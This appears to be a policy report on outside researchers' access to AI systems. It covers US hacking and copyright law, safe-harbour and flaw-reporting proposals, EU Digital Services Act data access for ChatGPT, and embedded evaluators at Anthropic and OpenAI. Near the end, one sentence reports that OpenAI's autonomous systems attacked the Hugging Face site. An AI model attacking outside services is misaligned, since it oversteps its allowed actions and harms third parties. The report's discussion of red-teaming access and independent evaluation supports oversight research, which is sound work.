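Researchers also fear lawsuits and prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and lets companies sue for losses. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, many audits would be crimes.

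Christian Sandvig, who had co-written *Auditing Algorithms* two years earlier, challenged the law in 2016 with three other academics and a journalism non-profit. By the main ruling in March 2020, only the free-speech claim of Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. They planned to post fictitious job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label each profile as fake so that real employers and applicants would not waste their time, but the sites' terms prohibited false information.

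In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Such terms are often long and change frequently, and few people read them. The judge also worried that criminalising breaches would in effect let private companies write criminal law. On this reading, a person commits the crime only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password check, without the right to do so. Someone who opens a test account and logs in with its password therefore does not commit it.

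The decision still left researchers at legal risk. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research, and noted that breaking a site's terms might bring civil liability under other laws. The ruling did not settle whether a company could withdraw its permission by sending a researcher a letter, as Facebook tried to do with NYU. ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* (2020) points out that courts outside the District of Columbia do not have to follow the ruling.

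In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, explain that the Court took a "gates-up-or-down" approach. A person who is entitled to information does not break this law by obtaining it for a bad purpose. The Court also limited the losses a company can sue over to those from technological harm, such as corrupted files. The Court did not decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier, so a company could still argue that a contract is enough.

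Neither case concerned a language model. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, a researcher who obtains forbidden output through an ordinary account has arguably only broken the terms of service, but the law is unclear. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But a hateful or biased answer may not count as a security flaw, and the policy does not stop companies from suing. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case.

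### The Copyright Office's decision of 2024

Section 1201 of another US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. An existing exemption already covered good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested one for research on bias in generative AI, and security groups and academics asked the Office to widen it to cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

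Supporters argued that account requirements, limits on queries and safety filters were technical measures that a researcher might have to bypass. Opponents included an app industry group and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that a broad exemption would cover televisions and disc players with AI features. They also argued that terms of service were the real obstacle.

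The U.S. Copyright Office agreed on that last point. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is important and probably does not infringe copyright, but recommends against the exemption because companies could still close the researchers' accounts under their terms. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* notes that NTIA had advised differently.

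The researchers lost, but it partly helps them that the Office thought the research they described was unlikely to break section 1201. A court could still disagree. The Office invited researchers to try again in the next round if they had better evidence, and suggested that Congress might wish to act. For now, the main obstacle is the researcher's contract with the company, which the company can waive.

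### The legal safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues drafted such a waiver. The company would promise not to sue over good-faith research under either of the two US laws, and would set aside any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, the researcher would accept conditions adapted from computer security:

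- Test only the systems that the company has opened to research.
- Report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal.
- Do not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm its users.
- If a flaw exposes other people's data, stop testing, report it and delete every copy.

The promise could not protect anyone from criminal charges. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime even for research, so Longpre and colleagues ask governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbour.

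The promise also gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024 Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Under the proposal, the company could not be the only judge, and a researcher who had followed the rules could defend the work in court.

### The technical safe harbour

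A company can suspend a researcher's account even if the researcher has a sound legal defence. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a technical safe harbour, which companies could provide in either of two ways.

The first is advance approval by a trusted third party, such as a university or a non-profit. Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing power and credits for AI models. Each approving body would receive its own API keys, the codes that identify who is querying a model, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. But Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

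The other way to protect researchers is a fair appeal after a suspension. Researchers would register their names, institution, API key, timetable and topic in advance, including any forbidden subjects they planned to test. When the company's systems flagged an account, its staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the institution was on an agreed list, whether the requests matched the plan and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. The company could still suspend an account that passed these checks, but it would have to explain why to the institution or the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

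This system suits academics better than other public-interest researchers. Southen, an artist with no listed institution, might not have qualified, even though his is the only suspension the paper describes. The Bloomberg reporters who tested GPT-3.5 might not have qualified either. The legal safe harbour avoids this problem because it depends on what researchers do, not where they work. The technical safe harbour could reduce the problem if newsrooms were on the agreed list and recognised bodies could vouch for freelancers.

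Registration also gives a company advance notice of a critical study. A third party could hold the research plans and release one only when the company flags the researcher's account.

### What six developers offered in 2024

Harrington and Vermeulen, of the consultancy AWO, compared six developers in a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation. The table shows what they found in August 2024.

| Developer | Free or subsidised API access for researchers | Known to have suspended researchers | Appeals process | Legal safe harbour |
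|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | For security research, unclear for safety research |
| Google | No | Unclear | Unclear | None stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, $1,000 in credits | Yes | Unclear | For security research, with Anthropic judging good faith |
| Cohere | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | None stated, but it allowed stress tests if users reported the results |
| Inflection | The study gives both answers | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
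| Midjourney | No | Yes | Unclear | None stated |

OpenAI's entry is open to dispute. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI read an early draft of their proposal and in January 2024 added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour. They rated the company's policy the closest to a full legal safe harbour but still found its scope ambiguous. The change suggests that a willing company can adopt part of the proposal within weeks.

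The access programmes mostly gave researchers credits without exempting them from usage policies. Anthropic's recipients, for example, still had to obey its ordinary policy. Anthropic also gave credits to ten researchers through NAIRR, but these were for climate projects and excluded research on its own model, Claude. OpenAI was more generous, offering NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. In its own programme, OpenAI did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at the company helped applicants.

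The companies had already suspended their usual enforcement on a small scale in 2023, when 2,244 people tested models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic and others at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The developers in effect provided a technical safe harbour, because they supplied special APIs with high query limits and did not ban participants for forbidden requests. But the participants worked on secure laptops at a single event, which is much easier to supervise than months of research at many universities.

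Harrington and Vermeulen recommend fast-track appeals for researchers and an independent body to decide who gets special access. They think a legal requirement may be necessary, because developers had been slow to give even the British government's AI Safety Institute early access to new models.

### A standard system for reporting flaws

Researchers who can test safely also need somewhere to report their results. Longpre and 33 co-authors addressed this need in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a year after the safe harbour proposal. In their summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several.

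The paper first proposes a standard flaw report. The report identifies the system, says when it was tested, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. Tags help the developer decide what to fix first. For harmful outputs, the report should also say how often they occur. If a harmful answer appears only 2% of the time, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it and may dismiss the report. The engineer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

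Developers would publish a disclosure policy covering which flaws they want reported, what testers may do and how the company will protect them from legal action. Longpre and Appel criticise companies that merely provide an email address. They want a reporting system that lets researchers stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces and fixes the problem. The company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken the rules. This commitment is much firmer than a promise that depends on the company's discretion.

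The paper also calls for broader flaw bounties, which are payments to people who report problems. Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws often limit the scheme to security, and the paper proposes including safety and trustworthiness. Payment could attract many weak reports, since almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something wrong. Requiring evidence of how often the error occurs would help to filter them out.

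Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and forward them to everyone who needs to act, such as the model's developer and the suppliers of its data. Companies often build products on another firm's model without telling the public, so a researcher may not know whom to warn. Because its collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, the centre would need strong security and should send each report only to organisations that can help fix the problem.

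### Adoption by companies and lawmakers

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report also favours legal protection for public-interest safety research and compares it to the protection that cybersecurity testers receive. The report was advice to the state and did not create any rights.

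The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 goes further. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and follow conditions much like those of Longpre and colleagues. However, the promise covers only evaluators who have been given access under the code, so it does not help a journalist without such access. The agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI admitted embedded evaluators in late 2026 also protect only approved evaluators.

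Most companies that sell AI had done much less by 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. It classed 46 vendors as proactive in clarifying their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

The policies most consistently invited reports about familiar security problems, such as unauthorised access to data. They most often excluded hallucination, where a model makes things up, and jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A company may still accept reports about a problem it excludes. In 2024, for example, Google left harmful outputs out of its bounty scheme but had a separate channel for reporting them. But a researcher who uses such a channel has no legal protection unless the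 company also promises it.

### Could malicious users pose as researchers?

If companies protect researchers' accounts, criminals have a reason to call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so anyone who uses a model to cause harm loses it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because fraudsters do not rely on a company's promise not to sue, and the promise would not cover fraud.

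The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbour. A suspension can stop someone before they do harm, whereas a review of their conduct may come too late. An attacker can already open an ordinary account or download an open model, so the extra danger is that someone posing as a researcher could keep working for longer on a model with no open equivalent. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off needs more empirical study. Four safeguards could reduce the risk, though each has a gap.

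Identity checks would stop casual impostors, who could not easily produce a university email address and a supervisor willing to vouch for them, but not someone who stole a researcher's API key or a real academic with a purpose other than research. Kogan, the academic who gave Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, would have passed such a check. Making the approving body responsible for misuse gives it a reason to look beyond credentials, but may also make it wary of controversial projects.

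Query logs can reveal misuse that an identity check misses. If someone registers a study of racial bias in hiring and then asks for help with a weapon, the company can see the mismatch and suspend the account. Logs are less useful when the approved topic is dangerous, because an impostor and a genuine researcher may send the same requests. They also let the company read a critical study before it is published. The company could limit this by using software to look for mismatches and letting staff read only the requests it flags.

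Tiered access deals better with dangerous topics. Researchers who swap names on résumés or ask about the news don't need harmful output, so they need only enough queries and permission to automate them. Registered researchers could test for hate speech or misinformation from their own offices. For the few subjects where a single answer could do serious damage, the company could require secure laptops, as at DEF CON, or supervised work on its premises. An impostor with a convincing email address would then gain little, but fewer people could study the most serious risks.

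Delayed publication protects against readers who might copy an attack, but not against a dishonest tester, who already knows how it works. The usual 90 days give a company time to fix the flaw. If the company cannot fix it by then, the researcher can still report that the flaw exists and how often it occurs, without the instructions for reproducing it. When several companies' models share a flaw, publishing as soon as one has fixed it would expose the others' users, so the coordination centre would need to set a common publication date. That date should be firm, because otherwise a company could suppress an embarrassing result by never finishing the repair.

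## Researchers' right to data under the EU Digital Services Act, and ChatGPT

A safe harbour protects researchers who test a system, whereas Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges companies to hand over data. The article applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so OpenAI will have to give qualifying researchers data about it from January 2027.

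### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) lets researchers get data that is already publicly accessible on a service, such as public posts. They apply directly to the company, which must provide the data without undue delay and, if technically possible, in real time. This mainly helps researchers collect data at scale, because a company can supply through an API what they would otherwise copy page by page.

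Article 40(4) lets researchers get non-public data. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator each EU country appoints for the DSA. If the regulator approves, they become vetted researchers for that one project, and the regulator requires the company to supply the data. In the two Facebook cases, by contrast, the company decided who got access.

Both routes are only for research into "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), published by the Commission's research service, list these risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Vetted researchers can also study whether a company's countermeasures work. Tests for racial bias or false election news would fit this list, but a study of chatbots' prose style probably would not.

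Non-public data comes with two extra conditions.

| Condition | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from commercial interests | Required | Required |
| Disclosure of who funds the research | Required | Required |
| Ability to keep the data secure and protect personal information | Required | Required |
| Data and time period necessary for the research and proportionate to it | Required | Required |
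| Affiliation to a research organisation | Not required | Required |
| Commitment to publish the results free of charge | Not required | Required |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the details of the vetted route and has been in force since 29 October 2025. Applicants declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project and name each funder, the amount and the duration of the funding. Under these rules, Aleksandr Kogan's contract with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate would have disqualified him only if he had disclosed it.

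### From application to delivery

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know how often ChatGPT's answers about elections are wrong when it has searched the web. The team asks for a random sample of 2,000 of these answers to users in Germany, with the questions, the cited sources and the model version, but without the users' names.

The team applies through the Commission's online portal. It can choose the German regulator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on, or go straight to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The Irish regulator decides in either case because OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland. The Irish regulator is also responsible for Meta, X, TikTok and Google. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own country's regulator because of the number of applications it expects.

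Coimisiún na Meán then either explains to the team why it cannot make the request or sends OpenAI a "reasoned request". The request specifies the data, how the researchers will access it, and the dates access starts and ends. The regulator also publishes a summary, from which other researchers can learn what they might ask for.

OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. When it asks, it must also propose an alternative. If OpenAI replied that it did not record the model version with each answer, the regulator would examine whether this was true and whether the gap was permanent.

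If OpenAI disagrees with the regulator's decision on the amendment, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator can decline to take part, and it can invite the researchers to join. Either side can end the mediation early. If the two sides do not agree, the regulator's decision stands.

OpenAI must deliver the data with whatever the researchers need to understand it, such as codebooks and records of changes. It cannot restrict standard analysis tools or impose its own deletion dates unless the reasoned request allows this.

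| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| The company asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |
| The company gives access | The date in the reasoned request |

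In *Time To Deliver*, Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) add these periods up to a maximum of 175 working days, or more than eight months. The process could take longer, because the regulator can extend the first 80 days if it gives reasons, and either side can go to court at any time. Seiling and colleagues recognise that a company could use every stage to gain time.

An eight-month delay would ruin many black-box audits, since the company might replace the model in the meantime. If the company has kept its logs, the delay does less damage to a study of them, because they record the old model's responses to users.

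### Trade secrets and secure environments

When a company objects that a request would expose a trade secret, it has to substantiate the danger. The regulator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how much the conditions of access already reduce that risk. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for example by adding security or confidentiality requirements, rather than a ground for automatic refusal.

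This is qualified transparency much as Frank Pasquale proposed it in 2010, except that academics can do the inspecting. In the German team's case, OpenAI might argue that its internal version names reveal how often it updates ChatGPT. The regulator could replace the names with code numbers, which would still let the team compare versions. It could also require the researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement or work in a secure processing environment.

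In such an environment, run by the company or a third party, researchers analyse data without taking a copy away. The operator must give each researcher a separate login with access only to the approved data, log what they do and provide enough computing power for the project. If OpenAI ran the environment, its staff might use the logs to follow a critical study as it developed, so a third-party operator is better for contentious work.

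The secure environment also makes it harder for a dishonest researcher to do what Kogan did. A vetted researcher could still photograph the screen or write down a name, but could not easily take out millions of records.

### Protecting people in the data

Vetted access does not depend on users' consent. This avoids the bias of data donation, but researchers may then read the messages of people who never agreed to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits this only on another legal basis, which for the company is its legal duty to obey the reasoned request. A company therefore cannot refuse simply by citing privacy law, as Facebook did when it objected to AlgorithmWatch's project on Instagram.

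Researchers need their own legal basis and must describe the risks to the people in the data. A data protection impact assessment, which sets out those risks and the measures against them, is mandatory where the risk is high. Coimisiún na Meán calls it good practice in uncertain cases. The regulator can consult the data protection authorities and set conditions on encryption, access, staff training, storage and deletion.

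Chatbot logs will be harder to protect with these safeguards than most social media data. Removing names from a conversation does not make it anonymous if the user has described a rare illness, an employer and a small town. The German team could reasonably have software remove such details first, then read what remains in a secure environment. They would lose some accuracy, because recognizing that an answer is wrong sometimes requires a detail that the software has removed.

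The amount of data matters too. If 20% of the 2,000 answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points. A sample of 20,000 would reduce it to about 0.6 points but expose ten times as many conversations, which would be hard to justify for this question. The team would have a good argument for a larger or more targeted sample if it were studying a rare harm. If the harm occurred in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no case.

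OpenAI may have to assess the privacy risks of ChatGPT separately. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in final form in September 2026, say that an impact assessment is likely to be mandatory where a very large service has identified systemic risks. A vetted researcher could ask for that assessment to learn what risks OpenAI had foreseen.

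### Where journalists and non-profits stand

Article 40 has no separate category for journalists. For public data, it explicitly includes researchers at non-profit bodies, so a campaign group or non-profit newsroom that does research can apply if it meets the other conditions. A reporter at a commercial newspaper is in a weaker position, because it is unclear whether the newspaper's wish to sell stories counts as a commercial interest. OpenAI has a much better reason to object if the newspaper is suing it or selling it articles.

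To get non-public data, applicants must belong to a research organisation, which EU law defines as a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. The organisation must work on a non-profit basis or under a public-interest mission that the state recognises. Under the DSA's preamble, civil society organisations can also qualify if they conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A non-profit with its own research staff therefore has a reasonable case for qualifying, but an ordinary newsroom does not.

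Regulators may apply the eligibility rules more strictly than the text suggests. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. According to Weller, only researchers at academic institutions can apply for vetted access.

A journalist's most realistic option is to join a university project. The delegated act accepts an employment contract or "any other form of legal association" with the research organisation, which could include a fellowship. But the arrangement suits slow investigations better than news. The team would have to publish its results free of charge, so the newspaper could not keep them behind a paywall. Competitors and everyone at the company would also be able to read in the regulator's summary what the team was studying.

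Researchers outside the EU can apply on the same terms if they study risks inside it and protect any personal data that leaves it. An academic in California can therefore request data that a reporter in Berlin cannot, though Seiling and colleagues expect many applicants from outside the EU to need a strong European partner.

### The first year of applications

By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications for researcher access, and applicants had withdrawn six, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The withdrawals suggest that many early applicants had misjudged what the process required.

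On 19 May 2026 the Commission and a group of national regulators met the companies to prepare for the first requests. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by then and were still assessing them. Most were for data from social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

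In mid-September Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any applications. They were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. Allowing for public holidays, an application submitted on the day of the May meeting would have reached its 80th working day at about that time. Regulators must therefore have extended the deadline for many of the 49, rejected them, or treated them as incomplete.

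In early September, however, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. Unless Weller had missed an approval, AlgorithmWatch had probably applied for the data but not received it. If the regulator approves the application, that will confirm that a non-profit can qualify.

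Applicants also have to work out what to ask for. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) compared several catalogues and found that Meta and Google mainly linked to existing data sets and APIs, while the online shop Zalando listed the widest range of data, including results from tests of new features. Researchers can request data missing from a catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists.

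Annabell traces part of the problem to the law, which never defines "data". When the Commission consulted on the delegated act, Amazon and Booking.com argued that the word should mean only raw quantitative data sets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta opposed requiring companies to create data they did not already have. The final act gives a broad list of examples, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do.

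### Enforcement of the public data route

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. It accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in June 2025, and in October it reached preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) identifies this as the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the Act.

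The decision also found that X's terms of service forbade scraping even by researchers who met the conditions of Article 40(12), and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In the United States, by contrast, Facebook had been able to rely on its terms when it shut out the New York University researchers. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations.

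If a company refuses a researcher's request for data, the researcher can complain to the Commission or a national regulator. The Commission does not rule on individual cases but looks for patterns that suggest a systemic breach. A doctoral student with a three-year grant may therefore help build a case against a company without ever getting the data.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. It had to qualify by itself, whereas some AI features were already covered because they belong to a designated service. Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, and the chatbot Grok is part of X.

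The Act defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that a chatbot meets this definition even though it writes an answer instead of listing links. The Commission agreed, describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website.

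Critics mostly question how well the DSA fits ChatGPT, not the decision to classify it. The media law scholar Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible, partly because many people use chatbots to search. But in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), he points out that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that pass on other people's content, whereas a chatbot also produces its own. Weller found the label odd and attributed it to the lack of a category for very large AI services. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users.

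OpenAI did not contest the label. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" and reports that OpenAI was preparing to meet the extra requirements.

ChatGPT's search feature clearly had enough users to be designated. OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, and the figure was 159.1 million at the time of the designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

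The companies have four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. News reports give different dates, from the end of December to the end of January. In early December 2026, researchers therefore still have no right to ChatGPT's data under Article 40. Mast notes that nothing happens automatically if OpenAI misses the deadline. The shopping platform Temu received its first fine almost exactly two years after its designation, for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

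### Search alone or the whole chatbot?

OpenAI's user figures cover only what it calls "ChatGPT search", and its statement on the designation used the same phrase. If the duties applied only to ChatGPT search, researchers could not ask for conversations in which ChatGPT answered from its training, including many of the conversations about health or loneliness that worry people most.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the duties may reach further. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the service and its "related systems", which might include the chat function. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate related systems. But Vermeulen and Lemoine also mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging service. That example supports the narrower reading.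 The Commission had not published its full decision in early September, when they and Mast were writing.

It is difficult to separate search from the rest of ChatGPT, because users no longer have to switch it on and ChatGPT automatically determines whether a question needs the web. If someone asks where to vote and ChatGPT answers without searching, it may give an outdated address. A researcher who sees only the answers that followed a search will miss all such errors.

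This is a good reason to include at least the questions that ChatGPT could have searched the web to answer but did not, even if the duties cover only search. It is a weaker reason to include a long conversation about a divorce, which has little to do with finding information on the web. Researchers who want such conversations will need the "related systems" argument, which OpenAI will probably resist.

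The EU's AI Act may cover some of what the DSA misses. Mast suggests that the AI Act could deal with risks in the model itself, while the DSA deals with the service as people use it. However, that would not help outside researchers, who have no access rights of their own under the AI Act.

### What researchers could ask OpenAI for

The delegated act's examples come from social media and online shopping, but most have a counterpart in a chatbot.

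| Data | What it could show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of answers, with questions and sources | How often real users get wrong answers | Privacy |
| Clicks on cited sources | Whether ChatGPT sends readers to news sites | Needs publishers' data for comparison |
| Results of tests on new features | Whether OpenAI had evidence that a change would cause harm | Trade secrets |
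| Records of changes to models and safety rules | Whether a shift in the answers followed a change in the system | Trade secrets and security |
| The topics that advertisers choose for their ads | Whether ads appear beside questions about illness | Advertisers' confidential information |
| Totals by country, language and topic | How many people might meet a given risk | OpenAI may not have compiled them |

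The sample of answers would be the most valuable, because the European Broadcasting Union lacked such a sample when it tested chatbots on the news. Mast similarly argues that OpenAI's internal tests take place under laboratory conditions and need to be compared with how people in the EU actually use the service.

If the German team asks only for answers about elections, someone has to sort the conversations by topic, and OpenAI could argue, as Meta has, that it need not create new data. If the team asks for a random sample of all conversations and sorts them itself, it will see far more private conversations than it needs. The narrower request is better for users, and a regulator could reasonably treat the sorting as part of giving access, since it only selects from data OpenAI already holds.

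Advertising may produce an early dispute. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, one week before the designation. The ads appear below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans, and advertisers supply "context hints" describing conversations where their products may be relevant. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) calls on OpenAI to publish these hints in the public ad archive that the DSA requires. Publishing them would show whether advertisers can ask for their ads to appear in conversations about a user's symptoms.

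Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist, arguing that the archive rules refer to ads aimed at particular groups of people, while a hint describes a topic. Even if that argument succeeded, a vetted researcher could still request the hints, since the delegated act lists data on ad targeting among its examples. The public would then learn about the hints from published research instead of the archive.

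Researchers are much less likely to get access to model weights. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and Article 40 does not explicitly exclude them. But applicants would have to show that they needed the weights to study systemic risk, and OpenAI would have its strongest case for objecting on trade-secret or security grounds. Even the DSA's right to an explanation of how a company's algorithms work belongs to regulators, not researchers.

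### Is there a right to run queries?

An input/output audit needs the AI system's answers to questions that the auditor has chosen. Article 40(4) probably does not provide them, because it gives access to data that a company holds, and the answer to a new question does not exist until someone asks it. The delegated act accepts that data can be withheld because it does not exist. The AI Act expressly lets the Commission examine general-purpose models through an API, which shows that lawmakers knew how to write a right to test.

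Existing records can give a vetted researcher some of the evidence needed for an audit. To check whether ChatGPT treats people differently by name, for instance, the researcher could compare its responses to real users who asked similar questions under different names. But those users would differ in other respects too, and the logs may contain few close matches. To get pairs of queries that are identical except for the name, the researcher would need to submit new ones. The researcher could also request the results of any tests OpenAI had run on that question.

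The public data route is more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but it is uncertain what that includes. On a narrow view, it includes only pages that anyone can open, such as conversations users have chosen to publish. An ordinary answer would not count, because only one person sees it.

There is a reasonable argument that ChatGPT's answers are public data. Like those answers, a page of Google results appears only after someone types a query, but anyone who types it can see the page. If those results are public data, so are the answers ChatGPT gives to any visitor who asks. The Commission would find it awkward to reject this comparison because it has chosen to treat ChatGPT as a search engine. The comparison is weaker for answers that draw on a user's earlier conversations, because another visitor could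 not obtain them.

If the broader view prevailed, the X decision would matter for chatbot audits. OpenAI could not use its terms of service to forbid automated queries by researchers who met the conditions, just as X could not forbid them to scrape public posts. OpenAI would still have some room to set reasonable query limits, and Article 40 does not specify how many queries are enough. The right would not clearly cover requests for hate speech or other forbidden material, so researchers who test safety filters would still need a safe harbour.

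## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The DSA may let researchers see how people use ChatGPT, but it gives them no clear way to examine a model that OpenAI has not released. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside organisations study unreleased models, along with training records and internal documents. Each company chose the organisations and agreed the terms with them by contract. These evaluators get only what the company has agreed to give them, without the regulator that enforces access for vetted researchers under the DSA.

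### The first offers and the open letter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first offer in a September essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei suggested METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and compared the role to that of the supervisors who work inside banks.

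OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The pledge followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve organisations that includes METR, replied with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted every company that builds the most advanced models to admit evaluators, who would examine serious incidents and the company's practices as well as its models. The first three conditions below come from the letter, and the others from The News International's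 *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

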